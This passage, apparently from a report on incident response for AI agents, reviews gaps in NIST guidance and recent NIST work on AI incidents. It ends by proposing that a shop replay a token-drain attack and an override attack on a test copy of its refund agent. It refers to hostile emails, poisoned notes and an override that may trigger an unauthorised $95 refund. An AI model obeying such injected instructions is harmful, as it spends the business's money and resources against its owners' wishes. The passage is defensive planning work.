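NIST's 2025 guidance covers the response in much more detail, including whom to tell and how to preserve evidence, but its recommendations don't mention AI agents. Its examples of removing an attack's effects include deleting malware and disabling breached accounts. A hostile email to the refund agent may involve neither malware nor a breached account. The recommendations also don't cover poisoned notes or retries that receive a new budget.

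NIST has begun to consider these gaps. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) listed prompt injection among attacks on AI systems and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. They proposed updating NIST's response practices for such attacks and writing separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) was still asking which example incidents would justify new guidance.

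NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers AI and cybersecurity more broadly. The December 2025 version is a preliminary draft. According to the National Law Review, it refers readers to standard cybersecurity practices where it has nothing specific to add about AI.

Standard practices are a reasonable starting point, but respondents to a US government request for information on agent security widely agreed that these practices need adapting to agents (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). Some asked the government for guidance on how to adapt them.

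Until better guidance arrives, the shop can test its own plan by replaying the token drain and the override on a test copy of the agent with a fake payment service. For the drain, it should measure how many tokens the agent uses after the alarm. For the override, it should check whether the $95 refund goes out and whether the clerk can find the second order without relying on the agent's answer.
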